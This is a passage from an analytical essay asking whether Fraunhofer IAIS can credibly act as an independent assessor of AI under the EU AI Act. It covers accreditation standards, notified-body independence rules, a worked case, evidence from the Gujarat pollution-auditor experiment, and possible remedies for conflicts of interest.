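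IAIS mentions neither accreditation nor notified status in its announcement of the department or in its 2026 profile. It very probably has neither, because it would have good reason to advertise them. The testing company DEKRA advertises its accreditation to certify biometric systems under the AI Act. The definitive records are the directory kept by DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, and the European Commission's public list of notified bodies.

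### What the rules demand

Accreditation bodies judge certifiers and inspectors by international standards. Their European network recommends ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, for assessments under the AI Act's own procedure (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*). The four authors work at DAkkS. The network recommends the same standard for most assessments under EU product laws, and ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, for a few.

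Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier must keep looking for risks to its impartiality and may not give in to commercial or financial pressure. It may not design or make the products it certifies, or offer its clients consultancy, which the standard defines as taking part in the design or production of such a product. These bans cover the whole legal entity the certifier belongs to. The person who decides on a certificate must not have carried out the evaluation.

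ISO/IEC 17020 is more flexible. Its 2012 edition divides inspection bodies into three types. Type A bodies must be fully independent of the companies that design, make or use the items they inspect. Type B bodies inspect only for their own parent organisation. Type C bodies may belong to an organisation that also designs such items, as long as no one inspects an item they designed. An institute like IAIS, which builds AI and tests it for others, would fit type C best.

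The AI Act has its own independence requirements for notified bodies, which appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an edition of the amended text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A notified body must be independent of the provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name), the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top management and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They also may not do anything else that might conflict with their independent judgement, in particular consultancy.

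This could be read as ruling out all consulting on high-risk AI or only consulting related to the kinds of system the body assesses. On either reading, a notified body is not allowed to advise a company on a product and then assess it.

A notified body must also have legal personality. IAIS has none of its own, so the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft would have to apply on its behalf. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft already holds accreditations for laboratories at other institutes. DAkkS's *Annex to the Partial Accreditation Certificate D-PL-11140-07-02* (2022), for instance, names it as the holder of a certificate for a testing laboratory at Fraunhofer IPA in Stuttgart.

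This arrangement would create a serious problem for AI certification. If the association were the notified body, high-risk AI developed at any of its 75 institutes could count against its independence. IAIS itself builds applications for finance and health, where some AI systems are high-risk. The authorities might accept a department strictly separated from the rest of the association, but the wording of the Act offers little support for this.

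Neither the AI Act nor ISO/IEC 17065 prohibits an assessor from charging the company it assesses. If the Act's own procedure requires a notified body, the provider may normally choose any one.

### When a company needs an outside assessor

Most high-risk AI systems do not need to be assessed by a notified body. Providers of AI for uses such as education, employment and credit scoring assess their own systems. Biometric systems are the main exception, but their providers may also assess their own systems if they fully apply harmonised standards, which are European technical standards recognised by the Commission. They must use a notified body if they apply the standards only in part, or if no such standards exist and the Commission has not issued specifications in their place. For systems used by the police or by immigration and asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority acts as the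 notified body.

The relevant product law sets the assessment procedure for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. AI that serves as a safety component counts as high-risk only if that law requires an outside assessment of the product. Jacobs and colleagues criticise this rule because AI can add risks that the product law did not anticipate. They note that some custom-made medical software does not count as high-risk even though a wrong decision based on it could kill a patient.

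*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026. It moved machinery to a separate regime and clarified that quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety function. A camera that checks metal parts for scratches would therefore usually not count as high-risk.

The same regulation postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Commission had proposed that the start depend on whether standards were ready, but Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). If the standards are late, many more providers of biometric systems will need a notified body.

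Until then, the Act does not require the AI assessments that IAIS carries out, and the Act's independence rules do not apply to them. Many will remain voluntary after 2027, though this could change if the Commission uses its power to extend outside assessment to the other listed uses. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute for the digital society, wants independent audits to become mandatory. It warns in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* that self-assessment may weaken oversight and the protection of fundamental rights.

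### A worked case

Suppose a company develops software that detects anger in callers' voices. Under the AI Act, this is emotion recognition, a high-risk biometric use. The company wants to sell the software in 2028 and asks IAIS for help.

IAIS has offered such help since August 2024, according to its *»AI Act« als Chance* (2024). Its experts would begin with a workshop and draw up a plan for managing the company's AI. They would then define processes and responsibilities, and build more than 80 checks into the software's development. IAIS calls the result "AI compliance by design". The team that developed the offer worked under Fabian Malms, who also led the institute's publicly funded certification project.

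The company has applied the harmonised standards only in part, so it needs a notified body. That body must examine the technical documentation and the company's quality management, including the processes that IAIS helped to set up. The company asks IAIS to carry out this assessment as well, since the institute's experts already know the product.

IAIS would have to refuse the assessment because it is apparently not a notified body. Even if the association had that status, the bar on consultancy would rule it out. Another department could not do the assessment either, because the bar applies to the whole notified body, not only to the people who gave the advice. If a company like DEKRA took on the assessment, it could not subcontract the technical tests to IAIS, because subcontractors have to meet the same independence requirements.

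IAIS could still test the software before the official assessment and tell the company what to fix. The notified body would then have to reach its own conclusion.

If the same company made software for ranking job applicants, the company would carry out the assessment itself, and IAIS could both advise it and test the software. The Act would not prevent the company from showing the test report to customers, who might take it for an independent judgement, especially if it did not mention that IAIS had also advised the company.

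### Does it matter who pays the assessor?

The best evidence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tests what happens when the plants no longer choose and pay their auditors.

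Under the existing safeguards, auditors needed a certificate, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees for a textile plant, the most common type in the study. Some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

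The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them, assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their results were closer to these checks. The other plants continued to hire their own auditors.

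Under the old system, 29 percent of the readings checked falsely showed that a plant met the pollution limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to submit such a false reading. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not simply come from better auditors. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants reduced theirs most.

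The trial tested all these changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries. But they cite similar evidence from a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

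AI assessment has the same basic weakness when the client chooses and pays the assessor. A second team can repeat a test of how often a camera misses scratches in dim light, just as a second laboratory can measure the same chimney again. But a judgement that a system is transparent enough or leaves people enough control is much harder to check, so an assessor who wants to please a client has more room to do so, and may not even notice the bias.

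The Gujarat auditors, however, competed in a market where some audits were priced below the cost of doing them honestly. IAIS has other sources of income and a scientific reputation to lose. The trial is a reason to distrust the payment arrangement, but it is not evidence that IAIS reports falsely.

### The case for and against IAIS

Nobody appears to have published a criticism of IAIS on these grounds. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act more generally for relying on private assessors under contract to the providers. The concerns about IAIS come from applying the independence rules and the Gujarat findings to its work.

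The best argument that IAIS can assess AI independently is that it can afford to lose a client. It is a non-profit with no shareholders, and base funding and grants cover part of its costs. If its budget is about €30 million, an assessment worth €100,000 brings in a third of one percent of that. Klingner and Behlau defended base funding because it lets institutes do research that no client has ordered. The same money could help an institute turn down a client who wants a favourable result, though Klingner and Behlau were not writing about AI assessment.

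That protection is weaker than it looks. Contracts with companies can increase an institute's base funding, so losing a client may cost IAIS more than the fee. The loss would also be a larger share of one department's income than of the whole institute's. If the six departments had equal budgets, the same contract would be worth 2 percent of the assessment department's income. A large client might also buy language models, training and advice, and could take all of that business elsewhere after a bad result.

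IAIS can also cite its published assessment catalogue, which it describes as a kind of gold standard in Germany, already in use at numerous companies. Outsiders can examine the criteria and object to them. But publishing a method does not guarantee honest results. Gujarat's auditors also used standard procedures to measure pollution, and many still reported false figures.

The institute's work as a developer is harder to reconcile with independence. Its assessment department cooperates closely with the five others, which build AI applications for sectors such as finance, health and media. IAIS also led the development of Teuken-7B, so it may be assessing its own work or a competitor's, depending on which model a client's product uses. But the development work also helps the institute's testers, who can ask colleagues how such systems fail.

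Other ties could matter in some assessments. Volkswagen's software company has a seat on the board of trustees, and a foundation set up by Lidl's founder supports the research in Heilbronn. An assessment for Volkswagen's software company or Lidl would raise doubts about independence even if IAIS did it for free.

IAIS's work on ISO standards is less of a problem. The institute may benefit if a standard resembles its own catalogue, but the AI Act requires notified bodies to take part in European standardisation or at least keep up with it. Experts from competing organisations can also challenge proposals that favour one organisation.

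IAIS is well placed to develop tests and to examine systems in which it has no other interest. It cannot credibly serve as an independent assessor of a product if it has advised the company on that product.

### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is for IAIS to write the methods and leave certification to others. This is close to the original plan, under which testing organisations would use the assessment catalogue. The new department already offers services to testing and certification companies as well as to AI developers. IAIS would lose some income from assessments, and its researchers would need another way to learn how their methods work in practice.

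Fraunhofer could also set up a separate certification company. That would solve the problem of legal personality, but the conflict of interest would remain if Fraunhofer controlled the company. ISO/IEC 17065 bars entities under a certifier's control from advising its clients, and an accreditation body would examine the links between the company and its parent.

Pooled fees would go further. Companies would pay into a common fund that pays the assessors. If someone other than the client chose the assessor, IAIS could no longer win work by being lenient, though headquarters might still count the money as industrial revenue and reward the institute for it. Assigning notified bodies to providers would require changing the AI Act, which lets providers choose. A voluntary scheme, such as the quality label that IAIS is helping to develop in MISSION KI, could introduce both measures without new legislation.

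IAIS could also take on the role that engineering colleges had in Gujarat, where they repeated auditors' measurements but did not themselves audit the plants in the study. IAIS would repeat a random sample of the AI tests carried out by commercial certifiers. This would need public funding, and IAIS would have to exclude systems it had helped to build.

A contract that let IAIS publish its findings without the client's approval would prevent the client from hiding a bad result, even if the client still paid for the work. The client could still ask IAIS to leave out trade secrets. IAIS does not publish its contracts with companies, so it is unclear whether they allow it to release results that a client dislikes.
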